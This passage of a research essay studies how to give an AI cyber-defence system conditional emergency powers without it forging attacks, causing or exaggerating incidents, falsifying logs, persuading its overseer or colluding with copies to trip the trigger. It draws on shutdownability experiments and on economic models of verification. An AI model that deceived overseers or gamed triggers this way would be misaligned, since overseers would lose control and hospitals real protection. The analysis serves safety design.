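This holds only for an agent that can rank every pair of outcomes. People often can't, and someone torn between two careers may remain torn after one employer offers an extra £100 a year. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training AI agents to have the same kind of gap in their preferences. The agent would prefer some runs to others of the same length but have no preference between runs of different lengths. With some other conditions, this implies that the agent will never give up anything to change when it shuts down, a property called Neutrality.

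In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train for this by having an agent play the same simple grid game 32 times. The agent collects coins and can press a button to delay its shutdown. Its reward shrinks each time it repeats a game length, so it learns to vary the length while collecting as many coins as it can within each one. On new grids, agents trained this way chose between lengths largely at random. Relative to the best possible result for the length chosen, they also did 11% or 17% better than conventionally trained agents, depending on the training method.

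That comparison leaves out a drawback. Thorstad points out that such an agent would still choose the short run about half the time even if the long one offered vastly more coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that counting total coins would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. Thornley argues that agents with Neutrality can be useful in that sense too, but Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this.

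### Would this work for a grant?

The idea can be applied to a conditional permission by replacing the length of the run with the permissions in force. The hospital system would have preferences among futures with the grant and among futures without it, but none between a future with the grant and one without. It would also never give up anything to change the chance of a grant.

This works well against false reports. Suppose forging an attack on a quiet day takes 1 point of effort. If the system forges one, it scores 99 instead of 100 when the officer makes no declaration, and 129 instead of 130 when she makes one. Forging leaves it worse off either way, so it doesn't forge the attack.

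The same problem arises with the urgent update. Suppose the officer declares an emergency exactly when a severe attack happens. On days without a declaration, the system scores 100 if it skipped the update and 99 if it installed it. On days with a declaration, it scores 80 if it skipped the update and 79 if it installed it. Skipping scores one point higher in both cases, so the system skips the update, even though installing it would raise the expected score from 98 to 98.8.

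Designers want this behaviour for shutdown, because the agent is not supposed to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, but a defensive system is supposed to prevent the attack that leads to the grant of autonomy. Thornley's proposal therefore has the same fault here as indifference to the emergency. Random choice makes the problem worse, because a system with no preference about the pharmacy laptop might choose at random whether to disconnect it.

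If the officer sometimes misses a severe attack, the update also improves the average day without a declaration. The system then has reasons both for and against installing the update, and Neutrality doesn't settle the choice.

A narrower version might work better. The system would be indifferent between two futures with the same attack but different permissions, and would still prefer a future without the attack. This closely resembles the grant-indifferent design. Thornley's proof concerns the length of a run, so someone would have to establish whether a similar guarantee holds here. Training would also be harder, because developers can easily see how long a run lasted or which permissions applied, but outside a simulation they may not know whether an attack was real.

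### Scoring the system as if it declined

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require gaps in an agent's preferences. It is meant for an agent that would rather finish its task than obey a request to stop or accept a new goal.

Suppose finishing the task earns 10 points and unplugging the off switch first loses 1. If the agent could ignore stop requests without penalty, it would have no reason to unplug the switch, because that would lower its score from 10 to 9. Hudson gives every action the score predicted for an agent that ignores requests, even if this agent will obey them, and adds a small bonus for agreeing to obey. With a half-point bonus, the agent's best option is to leave the switch in place, agree to obey and do the task, which scores 10.5. It gets the bonus whether or not anyone sends a request, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

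Hudson proves that this method makes an agent accept updates without changing how it otherwise pursues its goal, under conditions that include the agent being able to reject updates without penalty. In a grid experiment, an agent had to cross a tile that sent a legitimate shutdown command 90% of the time. Agents trained with the method accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs in the two relevant settings, about as often as the tile sent the command. Four other kinds of agent did so in less than 10% of runs. They included agents that received extra reward for shutting down and agents that could not reject the command once it arrived.

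In another experiment, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit could trigger an update to their goal. Agents trained with Hudson's method accepted 95% to 98% of the updates. Agents given a large reward for being updated also accepted many, but they often passed up a ripe fruit right beside them to look for one that might trigger an update. Like a defensive system that looks for an emergency, they neglected their task because the reward for switching was too large. But they did not learn the highest-reward strategy, which was to always head straight for an update.

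A hospital could adapt the method by scoring each ordinary action on its predicted result if the system declined the permission. A quiet day, a mild incident and a severe emergency would then be worth 100, 85 and 40, as in the grant-indifferent design. After a grant, a separate score would reward good use of the powers. This approach would also share the grant-indifferent design's weaknesses. The system would have no reason to gather evidence for a true alarm or prepare a tool for later use, because neither would improve a score that assumes it declines. Hudson's theorem covers updates and shutdown, so extra powers would need a separate proof.

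Holtman took a related approach in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021). The agent works out the best action in an imaginary world that differs from the real one in a chosen way, then takes that action in the real world. For the hospital system, this could be an imaginary world where no declaration brings wider powers.

### Tests on language models

Researchers appear to have tried only Thornley's proposal on large language models, not Holtman's correction or Hudson's transformation. Holtman used a simulated planner with perfect knowledge of its world, and Hudson names language models as a subject for future work.

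Cullen and colleagues trained four fairly small models on 2,048 written choices about when to shut down and how good a piece of work to deliver. They reran the experiments after finding that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of their earlier results. The figures here come from the October 2026 update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

The most relevant test asked whether the models would pay to influence their shutdown. In one question, a model writing a legal brief has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, which would leave it with a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can spend time on a script that reduces the chance of an early shutdown to 25%, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. The averages are

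- without the script: 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 9 = 5.1
- with the script: 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.5

A model that maximises its average score writes the script, but a model with Neutrality doesn't, because the script lowers its score at both shutdown times.

After Thornley's kind of training, the models gave something up to influence shutdown in 66% to 93% of their answers, 5 to 20 percentage points less than after conventional training. When the gain was small, the difference was 17 to 27 points, and two models did so less than half the time. Added randomness alone would have moved these rates towards 50%, not below it, so the models probably learned something about shutdown. However, they still usually gave something up to influence it, and the questions were only about imaginary shutdowns.

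No comparable test of a grant seems to exist. Developers could try the grant-indifferent design by running each simulated attack with and without the permission, then subtracting the average difference in reward from the runs with it. This would require only a training reward, not an explicit utility function. Developers could then ask the model to report how many machines an intruder controls, and check whether its count still rises when a higher number would unlock powers it needs.

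## Can the trigger be placed outside the system's influence?

Making a system indifferent changes what it values. Designers could instead leave its values alone and stop its actions from affecting the trigger. On the invented scores for the hospital system, the permission is worth 30 points on a quiet day, so a false alarm pays when

d × 30 > c

where d is how much the alarm adds to the chance of a grant and c is what the alarm costs the system. If d is zero, no alarm is worth even the smallest effort. The 30 could be 3,000 and the answer would be the same. The designers therefore don't need to know how much the system values its powers. The grant-indifferent design, by contrast, depends on getting that number right.

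Armstrong recommended using something like a quantum measurement as the event in his indifference method, because its probability stays constant. This choice also avoids dividing zero by zero. His correction uses the average utility of the worlds with each result, and if the AI worked out beforehand that one result was impossible, the average for that result would be undefined.

But a quantum measurement carries no information about whether hackers are attacking. Suppose severe emergencies occur in 2% of weeks and a random device grants the permission in 5% of weeks. The hospital would have the powers in only 5% of its emergencies, and 98% of the grants would come in weeks without one. Combining chance with a real trigger is not much better. If a coin toss cancelled half of the officer's declarations, the system would gain half as much from a false alarm on average, but the hospital would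 also lack the powers in half of its real emergencies.

### Why a useful trigger responds to the system

Suppose a sensor detects attacks on the hospitals' network and activates the permission automatically. Let h be the amount by which something the system does, or fails to do, raises the chance of a severe attack. The sensor fires with probability t1 if there is an attack and t0 if there isn't. If the system can affect the sensor only through the attack, its behaviour raises the chance of a grant by

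h × (t1 − t0)

If a sensor catches 95% of attacks and fires in 1% of quiet weeks, a careless firewall change that makes an attack 10 percentage points more likely makes a grant of autonomy 9.4 points more likely. A better sensor would make this worse, because the difference between those two rates (t1 − t0) would be larger.

The product is zero only if one of its factors is. If h is always zero, the system can't make attacks more or less likely, so it can't help prevent them. If t1 equals t0, the trigger doesn't depend on whether an attack happens, as with the random device.

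A trigger can escape this problem if it doesn't respond to the local attack. For example, the hospital could use an index of attacks on other hospitals' networks. The index is informative because criminal gangs run campaigns, and a campaign that reaches this hospital has often reached others in the same week. If the defensive system lets a gang in through its own firewall, it causes an attack here but not a campaign elsewhere. In the notation used for the shutdown button, p(index fires | attack) can be high while p(index fires | do(attack)) is no higher than in any other week. A declaration by a national cyber agency would work the same way, as long as the agency didn't rely on this system's reports.

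Such an index leaves the system's good incentives in place. When the index has fired, the system scores 130 if nothing happens and 80 in a severe emergency. When it hasn't, the scores are 100 and 40, so the system prefers that nothing happens in both cases. The system had a reason to cause a mild incident when the officer might declare an emergency over it, but now such an incident lowers its score by 10 or 15 points. The system still values its powers, so unlike the grant-indifferent design, it has a reason to prepare tools for using them.

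The system can't unlock the permission by reporting an attack itself. If a gang attacks only this hospital, the index won't register it, and the system won't get permission, however strong its evidence.

### How often an outside index would be wrong

That mismatch between what a trigger measures and the need it is meant to track is called basis risk. Suppose the index fires in 80% of the weeks in which the hospital has a severe emergency and in 3% of the others. Both figures sound respectable. Over 1,000 weeks, with emergencies in 2% of them, the average result would be:

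| | Index fires | Index stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 16 weeks | 4 weeks |
| No emergency | 29 weeks | 951 weeks |

The system would receive its powers in about 45 weeks and need them in only 16 of those, so about 35% of grants would be warranted. It would not receive its powers in a fifth of emergencies. Quiet weeks are so common that even a 3% error rate in them would produce more unwarranted grants than there are emergencies. For half the grants to be warranted, that error rate would have to fall to about 1.6%.

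Whether this is good enough depends on how much harm an unwarranted grant does. An earlier example deducted 36 points whenever the system had its wide powers, to reflect the designers' other concerns. With that deduction, a grant gains 4 points in a severe emergency and loses 6 in a quiet week. Over 1,000 weeks, the warranted grants would gain 64 points and the unwarranted ones would lose about 176, so the hospital would do better with no permission at all. If the deduction were below about 33.5, the index would be worth having. The deduction is an invented number and the conclusion is sensitive to it, but the example shows that a trigger can be bad even if nobody can manipulate it.

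Insurers made the same trade-off in farming. Clarke (2011) explains in *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance* that traditional crop insurance was too expensive to sustain, partly because assessing losses costs a lot and partly because of moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. Index insurance instead pays out according to measurements at a weather station, which a farmer can't change by neglecting her crop. But she gets nothing if insects destroy the whole crop in a year when the station records good weather.

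Clarke compared maize harvests in 31 subdistricts of an unnamed developing country with what weather insurance would have paid. He expressed each payment as a share of the largest in that product's record. This share averaged 29.7% over all years and 52% for the 13 worst harvests, but in five of those 13 cases the insurance would have paid nothing. The harvest figures were averages for whole subdistricts, so payments probably matched any single farm's harvest less well.

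He also proves that the most cautious farmers should not buy such cover, because in the worst case a farmer loses the crop, receives no payment and has still paid the premium. A hospital could make the same kind of mistake by cutting its night staff because the system has emergency powers. In the four emergencies that the index missed, the hospital would have neither the staff it cut nor the system's emergency powers.

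### Interfering with the signal

A party that can't control an event may still control how it is measured. Two Colorado farmers with rainfall insurance couldn't cause a drought, but they took part in a scheme to falsify rainfall records. According to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* (2024), a press release from the US Attorney's Office in Colorado, members of the scheme covered rain gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone and cut their wires. The farmers agreed to pay more than $6.5 million and were sentenced to two and six months in prison.

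Somebody may have tampered with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, near Paris, in April 2026, when users of the betting site Polymarket were wagering on the city's daily high. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes on 15 April. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that one user won $20,000 that day, and that another bet won $14,000 from a similar jump nine days earlier. The national weather service complained to the police, but the April reports do not establish what caused the jumps.

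Ruben Hallali, whose company certifies insurance that pays out on such readings, was one of the people who noticed. In The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*, he describes "an isolated jump, at one single station". This supports using several sensors and distrusting any whose readings don't match those of nearby sensors.

The hospital could install a sealed monitoring device with its own hardware, to which the defensive system has no password. The device would keep its own record, so forged logins would no longer work. But the system could still mislead the device without breaking into it, just as a farmer can cover a rain gauge without opening it. It could send bursts of failed logins past the device, perhaps while claiming to run a security drill. Several devices inside the hospital wouldn't necessarily expose this, since the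 system works across the whole network and could affect them all. A measurement by the hospital's internet provider would be harder to fake.

None of these precautions helps if the system lets in a real gang, because the sealed device would then correctly report a severe attack.

### Causing the event that the trigger measures

The 2018 dispute over the American homebuilder Hovnanian is an example of people influencing the event itself. It concerned credit default swaps, which work much like insurance. The buyer pays regular fees, and the seller pays out if a company defaults on its debts. GSO, an investment firm owned by Blackstone, held $333 million of these swaps on Hovnanian, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Is Said to Slash Its Position in Controversial CDS Trade* (2018), and would profit from a default.

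GSO offered Hovnanian cheap financing, and in return Hovnanian agreed to default on a small part of its debt. Solus, a firm on the other side of the bet, sued. Solus Alternative Asset Management's *Complaint* (2018) says that Hovnanian would miss a $1.04 million payment to its own subsidiary, $40,000 more than was needed to trigger the swaps, although it had nearly half a billion dollars in cash. The complaint also alleges that the deal included a new bond designed to trade at a low price, because the payout on a swap grows as the company's cheapest debt loses value. If so, the plan was to cause the event and also to make it look more severe. These are Solus's allegations, not a court's findings.

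A federal court declined to block the plan in January 2018, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CDS Market Integrity After Hovnanian* notes. Hovnanian missed the payment at the start of May. After the two investment firms settled, Hovnanian made the payment and kept its financing, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Solus Settle Fight Over Hovnanian CDS Trade* (2018). The trigger condition was never met because Hovnanian paid within the grace period.

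The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which writes the standard terms for these contracts, changed them the next year. Under its *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement*, a missed payment counts only if it results from or leads to a deterioration in the company's finances. A committee decides, and the guidance lists warning signs for it to weigh, such as that the company had enough cash, owed the money only to an affiliate, or missed the payment under an arrangement whose essential purpose was a swap payout. ISDA says the new terms apply to new contracts on companies and financial institutions, but not to those on governments. It also offered a way to add the terms to older contracts.

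The change ties the trigger more closely to the condition it is supposed to represent, real financial trouble. But ISDA admits that nobody can write an exhaustive definition of a staged default, and that the new test may exclude some payments that a company missed for innocent reasons. The committee has no duty to investigate and may presume that a default is genuine unless it has information to the contrary, so a party that hides its arrangement well could still succeed.

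A hospital could adopt a similar test and count an attack only if it did real damage or clearly threatened to. This would rule out a staged intrusion that hurt nobody. The ransomware attack that came through the firewall would still count, because it encrypted half the patient files.

### How independent is a human decision?

ISDA replaced a fixed threshold partly with human judgement, which the hospital already relies on. A duty officer can notice that an attack looks odd in ways that no rule covers. She is a good trigger to the extent that she forms her own view of the attack. If she forms it by reading the system's messages, the system may be able to influence her more than it could influence any sensor.

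Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled humans persuade people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

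The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt their partner had lied or made things up.

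An incident report can easily contain more addresses, times and file names than any officer could check at three in the morning. The findings therefore suggest limiting the system to a short report in a fixed format. This would reduce its influence but not remove it, because the slowed AI still matched the coached debaters, who moved people by 9.7 points.

The experiment differs from the hospital case because its participants were online volunteers giving opinions on policy, whereas a duty officer is trained and makes a factual judgement for which she is accountable. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was only somewhat smaller among better-informed participants (5.4 points) than among less-informed ones (7.0 points). The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, so the results measure its ability to do so, not its inclination. They suggest that a misaligned system might target the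 people who audit AI systems, but they did not test this.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This drop is reassuring about elections but much less so about emergencies, because the officer has to be wrong for only a few minutes.

Information from sources independent of the system would probably protect her judgement better than a warning about persuasive machines. Before opening the system's report, she could telephone the pharmacy, ask the internet provider what it sees, or look at the sealed device. She may not have time for these checks, because the permission exists mainly for attacks that take minutes.

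Requiring two officers to agree would help only if they have different sources. If the system has a 60% chance of misleading each officer and they judge independently, it misleads both 36% of the time. If the same paragraph of the same report convinces them both, the figure stays near 60%. The rule would also make a real attack less likely to be confirmed. If each officer would recognise one 90% of the time and they judge independently, both would recognise it only 81% of the time.

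### How independence can disappear

A trigger that is independent of a system today may not stay independent. When GSO bought its swaps, the payout depended on whether a separate company paid its debts. GSO then gained influence over whether the company paid by offering it a loan, without any change to the swap contract.

Suppose the hospital's index counts attacks reported by 20 other hospitals. At first, people at those hospitals write the reports. Then the vendor sells the same defensive system to 12 of the hospitals, and the copies take over the reporting there. The copies could raise the index together by cooperating, but they might also do so without cooperating. If a software update made every copy slightly more alarmist, reports from all 12 hospitals would increase in the same week, and the index would rise as it would during a national campaign. Britain's planned Cyber Shield could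 create the same problem for any index that relied on its agents.

The grant can extend the system's reach too. The hospital system can act against the servers that criminals use to attack other hospitals only once the index has triggered the grant. It could then disable the servers attacking its own network and leave the rest of the gang's servers running, so that other hospitals stay under attack and the index stays high. The grant therefore lets the system influence an index that it couldn't influence before, and that index determines when the grant should end. The hospital could make the powers expire after a fixed time, but it would then need some other basis for deciding whether to renew them.

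The trigger doesn't have to be perfectly independent of the system if the system loses something by interfering. Suppose an attempt to raise the index loses the system 1 point and a grant of powers gains it 30. The attempt is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a grant by more than 1 in 30, or about 3.3 percentage points. This threshold falls as the number of copies grows. If 12 copies receive their powers from the same index and each values the others' scores as much as its own, the total gain is 360 points, and an attempt is worthwhile if it raises the chance by more than about 0.28 percentage points. The copies also have more ways to influence the index than a single system does.

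A hospital would therefore have to test the trigger's independence more than once. Before the system gained a new customer, tool or data connection, human testers with the same access could try to make the index fire. The hospital would need a different trigger if they succeeded, but a more capable system might still find a way even if they failed.

Designers could also have the system plan as if it couldn't influence the trigger, even if it actually could. Holtman uses this approach, in which the system plans in an imaginary world, to design an agent whose goals people can revise through an input terminal and whose incentive to manipulate the revisions is suppressed. For the hospital, designers could replace the officer's declaration in the system's model with one that arrives at fixed odds, whatever the system does. Influencing her would then have no benefit in the system's plans. This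 requires a planner with an explicit model of the world that its designers can edit, and today's language models don't come with one.

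## Can checking and penalties keep reports honest?

A hospital without a good enough outside trigger has to rely partly on the defensive system's reports, but it can check them and penalise false ones. Economists have long studied similar arrangements for budgets, taxes and insurance claims, where the person who knows the facts can gain by misstating them.

### A limit with an escape clause

*Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) presents the closest economic model to a conditional permission. A principal, such as a company's headquarters, leaves a decision to an agent, such as a division manager. The agent knows better than the principal what the situation calls for, but prefers a higher action than the facts justify, such as a bigger budget. The principal can't pay the agent to be honest, and can only choose which actions to allow and pay for a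 check that reveals the truth.

In the simplest version, from Halac and Yared's 2016 working paper, the payoffs are

- principal: −(γ − π)² / 2
- agent: −(γ + β − π)² / 2

where γ is the action that the facts justify, π is the action the agent takes, and β is the agent's bias. The principal does best when π equals γ, and the agent when π equals γ + β.

Suppose the action is the number of machines that the hospital system disconnects during an attack, and that it always wants to disconnect ten more than the facts justify. If checking is cheap enough and worth doing at all, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent acts freely up to a limit. If the limit is much too low for the situation, the agent can ask for a check and then take the action that the facts justify. With a limit of 50 and an escape clause that opens at 60, the rule works like this:

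| Machines the facts justify | Machines the system prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | It disconnects 30 without asking |
| 45 | 55 | It disconnects 50, the limit |
| 55 | 65 | It disconnects 50, because a request would fail |
| 90 | 100 | It asks for a check, then disconnects 90 |

The clause allows a full response to a large attack. It also keeps the system honest about smaller ones, because the officer would check a claim of 90 and find that the facts justify only 45. Halac and Yared prove that checking every case is never the best rule, however cheap the checks are, because the principal can save money by allowing very small actions without a check. They also suggest that extreme situations may be cheaper to verify because they are more visible, which would suit a clause reserved for severe attacks.

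### When checks are expensive

When checks cost more, the principal may do better by checking only mid-sized claims and accepting the largest without a check. For example, a system that wants to disconnect 65 machines gains nothing from a claim that would commit it to disconnecting at least 120. The drawback is that the principal must let some systems do more than the facts justify even after checking them, because otherwise they would avoid the check by making a very large claim.

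This works only if the agent's bias is moderate. If the agent always wants more, the escape clause is the best rule whenever checking is worthwhile. The hospital system is closer to the second case, because its wide powers are worth 30 points to it even on a quiet day. If the hospital stopped checking the largest claims, the system would have a reason to make the largest claim every time.

The escape clause also requires self-discipline from the principal. When the facts justify disconnecting 55 machines, a check will show staff that 55 is the right number, but the rule requires them to refuse. If they can't bring themselves to refuse, the system will ask for a check whenever the facts justify more than 50. Halac and Yared show that an escape clause is still the best rule for a principal with this weakness, if checking is worthwhile. The principal may also want to attach a small penalty to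 each request so that the agent asks less often.

### The lowest detection rate that deters a false alarm

In this model, the principal checks every request under the clause and always learns the truth. Refusing false requests is then enough punishment, because a liar ends up no better off than if it had been honest. A hospital that misses some lies also needs to penalize the ones it catches.

The earlier inequality for false reports gives the lowest detection rate that deters one. If G is the gain from a successful false alarm, P the penalty for a detected one and q the chance of detection, honesty is the better choice when q × P is greater than (1 − q) × G, which means

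q > G / (G + P)

For the gain of 30 on a quiet day, the minimum detection rates are:

| Penalty | Minimum detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 40 | 43% |
| 60 | 33% |
| 300 | 9% |

In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) derive the same fraction for a home exam in which students report their own scores and the examiner can retest some of them in class. They require that honest students never lose marks. If the harshest penalty for cheating is a mark of zero, and some students deserve zero, the examiner must retest everyone to grade them all accurately. Similarly, a hospital whose only penalty for a false request is to refuse it would have to detect every false request.

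The detection rate is lower than the share of alarms the hospital checks, because some checks miss the lie. If a check exposes a lie 80% of the time, the hospital has to check 54% of alarms when the penalty is 40, or 42% when it is 60.

The detection rate also has to be high enough in every situation the system can recognise. Suppose half of all alarms come at night, and the hospital detects 60% of false alarms by day but only 10% at night. The average of 35% is above the 33% minimum for a penalty of 60, but the system can still gain by lying at night.

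The hospital may not know how much the system values its powers. If they are worth 300 points instead of 30, a penalty of 60 deters false alarms only if the detection rate is above about 83%. A very large penalty would allow for this uncertainty, but it could also deter true alarms. Suppose the officer checks every alarm and mistakes 5% of true ones for lies. In a severe emergency, where the permission raises the system's score by 40, an honest alarm is worth 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × P, where P is the penalty. If the penalty is above 760, the system scores higher by not reporting a real attack.

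### What counts as a penalty for an AI system

Narrowing the system's powers for a month would lower its score, but it would also leave the hospital less protected. Once staff have exposed a false alarm, they may decide that they need the system's full powers and drop the penalty. If the system expects this, the threat of a penalty will do little to deter false alarms. The hospital could make the threat more credible by having a second system ready to take over.

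The threat of permanent replacement may not deter the system at all. If the system cares only whether the machines work, and expects its replacement to protect them equally well, it loses nothing by being replaced.

For a language model, a penalty could instead be a low reward during training. Training changes what the model tends to do, so the penalty doesn't have to deter the model as a fine deters a person. The formula still matters. Suppose a false alarm earns 30 points when it goes undetected and loses 60 when the trainers detect it. If they detect only a quarter of false alarms, lying earns 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 60 = 7.5 points more than honesty on average, so training would tend to encourage lying. Trainers can detect many more false alarms in a simulation, where they know the truth about every attack, but the model may behave differently in a real hospital.

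### Checking before or after the grant

If the officer checks a report before the grant, a system caught lying never receives the powers, but the delay makes them less useful in a real emergency. Suppose the permission is worth 40 points in a severe emergency and loses 4 points for every minute she spends checking. A five-minute check halves its value, and a ten-minute check eliminates it. She could instead check a random third of alarms before the grant, which would be just enough to deter lying with a penalty of 60 if her checks never missed a lie. A third of real emergencies would still face the delay.

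Checking afterwards avoids the delay, but the system has already used its powers. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study a principal who awards a prize, such as a job or a grant of money, on the strength of what applicants claim. She learns the truth later and can then destroy only a fraction c of the prize's value to the winner. The winner has already enjoyed part of it, and her attempt to take back the rest may fail. Applicants stay honest only if

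chance of winning honestly ≥ (1 − c) × chance of winning with the best lie

Suppose an alarm always gets the system wide powers, and the hospital can take back 70% of their value. To keep the system honest by this means alone, the hospital would have to give it a 30% chance of wide powers on quiet days, which would defeat the purpose of restricting it.

The hospital therefore needs a penalty beyond taking the powers back. If the 30 points build up evenly over thirty days and investigators always expose a lie after three, the system keeps 3 points, so a further penalty of more than 3 points deters lying. If they expose only half of all lies, the further penalty has to exceed 33 points. The timing of exposure affects the incentive because the hospital can't always recover everything the system has gained. For example, it can't undo an attack on a foreign server.

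Wide powers could also help the system avoid the penalty, for example by letting it alter the logs that investigators need. The hospital should keep those logs, and the controls that impose the penalty, beyond the reach of the emergency powers. The hospital can also divide the powers, as an escape clause does. The system could isolate a ward immediately, since staff can easily reverse that, but the officer would have to check its report before it acted outside the network. Isolating the ward might stop the theft of data while she checks. If only an attack on a foreign server would stop it, she still has to choose between acting quickly and making sure the report is true.

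### Exaggerated reports and altered evidence

A system that exaggerates reports a real intrusion but overstates its size. If it reports thirty compromised machines when there are three, examining a few at random will almost certainly expose the error. A small exaggeration is harder to catch. Suppose the threshold for the permission is ten machines, and the system reports ten when there are eight. An officer who examines three of the ten at random has a 47% chance of picking only compromised ones and missing the error.

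Even if she finds an error, two errors in ten may look like honest mistakes. Suppose she refuses permission whenever she finds one but imposes the 60-point penalty in only half of those cases. In a mild incident, where permission is worth 35 points, the system expects to gain 0.47 × 35, or about 16.3 points, and to lose 0.27 × 60, or about 16.0, so exaggerating still leaves it slightly better off on average.

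So far the officer has been able to see the facts once she looks, but an agent may be able to change what she sees. *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* (Picard, 2025) distinguishes models in which the insurer pays to verify a claim from models of costly state falsification, in which the policyholder spends resources to stop the insurer from detecting an inflated claim. Carmakers did something similar when they installed software that reduced a vehicle's emissions only during tests.

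Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, analysed a contract between two parties, one of whom has an uncertain income and can falsify the amount at a cost. For many kinds of falsification cost, the best contract that prevents falsification ignores differences among low incomes. Among higher incomes, it adjusts the payment by less than a pound for each extra pound of income. A hospital could similarly expand the system's powers gradually as the measured attack grows. If the system loses 2 points by faking another compromised machine and gains powers worth only 1.5, it has no incentive to fake one. With a single threshold, one fake machine can unlock all the powers. But gradual powers may be too weak in a real attack. Lacker and Weinberg also found that the best contract overall may allow some falsification.

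*Test Design under Falsification* by Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) develops that last point. It models an agent that wants a tester's approval and can secretly alter what the test measures, but loses more the larger the change. One remedy is to set a higher standard than the tester needs. Suppose the hospital wants to grant the permission when an intruder controls at least ten machines. The permission is worth 35 points to the system, which loses 2 points for each compromised machine it fakes. With a threshold of ten, a system that has found three compromised machines can fake seven more and lose only 14 points. With a threshold of 27, a system that has found nine would have to fake 18 and lose 36 points, which is more than the permission is worth. A system that has found ten needs only 17 fakes and loses 34 points, so it still gets the permission.

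This separates the cases correctly, but only because the system exaggerates real emergencies. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and prove that the best tests rely on it when the tester can't observe the falsification. It would work badly in a hospital, because the people fighting the attack would be relying on false logs. The method also works less well as faking gets easier, and software can write a log entry with almost no effort. When faking takes no effort, the test is useful only if the tester can detect it. A record that the system cannot edit is therefore more useful than a higher threshold.

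### Does a penalty leave the motive in place?

Soares and colleagues object that a penalty can lead a system to search for forms of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. They argue that such a search is dangerous even if the designers expect it to fail. They compare adding a penalty to putting a cooling element in a toaster that burns bread, to compete with the heating coil. They would prefer a system that never has the incentive to deceive.

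Supporters of penalties can reply that deterrence can work even on a system that is tempted to misreport, as long as it makes honesty the better choice. Tax audits do this for many people who would like to pay less. The hospital can also avoid much of the problem of definition by penalising any large gap between the report and the facts, however it arose.

The reply works as long as the system can't do much to lower the detection rate. A penalty of 60 deters a false alarm on a quiet day when the chance of detection is 40%. If the system finds a way to lower the chance to 30%, the same lie earns it 3 points on average. The hospital measured its detection rate on the lies it knew how to look for, and a more capable system is more likely to find others. Penalties are therefore more reliable for a limited system with modest emergency powers than for the smarter-than-human agents that concern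 Soares and colleagues.

Reducing the motive also makes the penalty more effective. If an imperfect indifference correction left the permission worth only 5 points on a quiet day, a penalty of 60 would deter false alarms at a detection rate of about 8%. The system would also have much less to gain from searching for a new way to lie.

### Emergencies that pass the check

Checking whether an emergency is real can't deter a system from bringing one about, as in the firewall example. The officer would never find a false report, however often she checked, so the penalty for false reports would never apply. If mild incidents are enough to unlock the permission, better checks could even encourage this behaviour, because a system that can no longer gain from inventing a mild incident might let one happen instead.

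Checks help if the hospital also grants the permission only for severe attacks, because causing one would lower the system's score. The system would still have a reason to exaggerate mild incidents, but with a penalty of 60, a detection rate above 37% removes that reason. This combination fails if the system gives too little weight to the damage, because causing a severe attack then raises its score, and the attack will pass any check of whether it is real.

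To deter that system, investigators would have to establish who caused the attack as well as whether it happened. Germany's limit on government borrowing has included a similar condition about cause since 2010. Halac and Yared note that its escape clause covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies only if they are outside the government's control.

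## Can the permission be denied to a system that caused its own emergency?

AI researchers have begun to work on a condition like Germany's for agents that learn to follow rules. They want to prevent norm avoidance, which means bringing about an exception to a rule in order to escape the rule without formally breaking it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives an example from the COVID-19 lockdowns, when dog adoptions rose worldwide, partly because people wanted a way around the limits on going out. People who adopted a dog for that reason obeyed the lockdown but defeated its purpose. A police officer in the street couldn't have told them apart from people who had wanted a dog for years and did nothing wrong by walking it.

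### Pac-Man and the orange ghosts

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) treats a conditional permission as an exception to a prohibition. For example, a traffic code may forbid drivers to proceed at a red light but permit them to turn right when it is safe. In Neufeld's method, a program uses the rules and the current facts to check whether an action is forbidden, and the learning agent receives a punishment if it is. Neufeld tested the method on a version of the video game Pac-Man in which the agent was forbidden to eat the ghosts, although eating them raised its score. The program considers only the current action and the current state of the game, so the punishment doesn't depend on how the agent reached that state.

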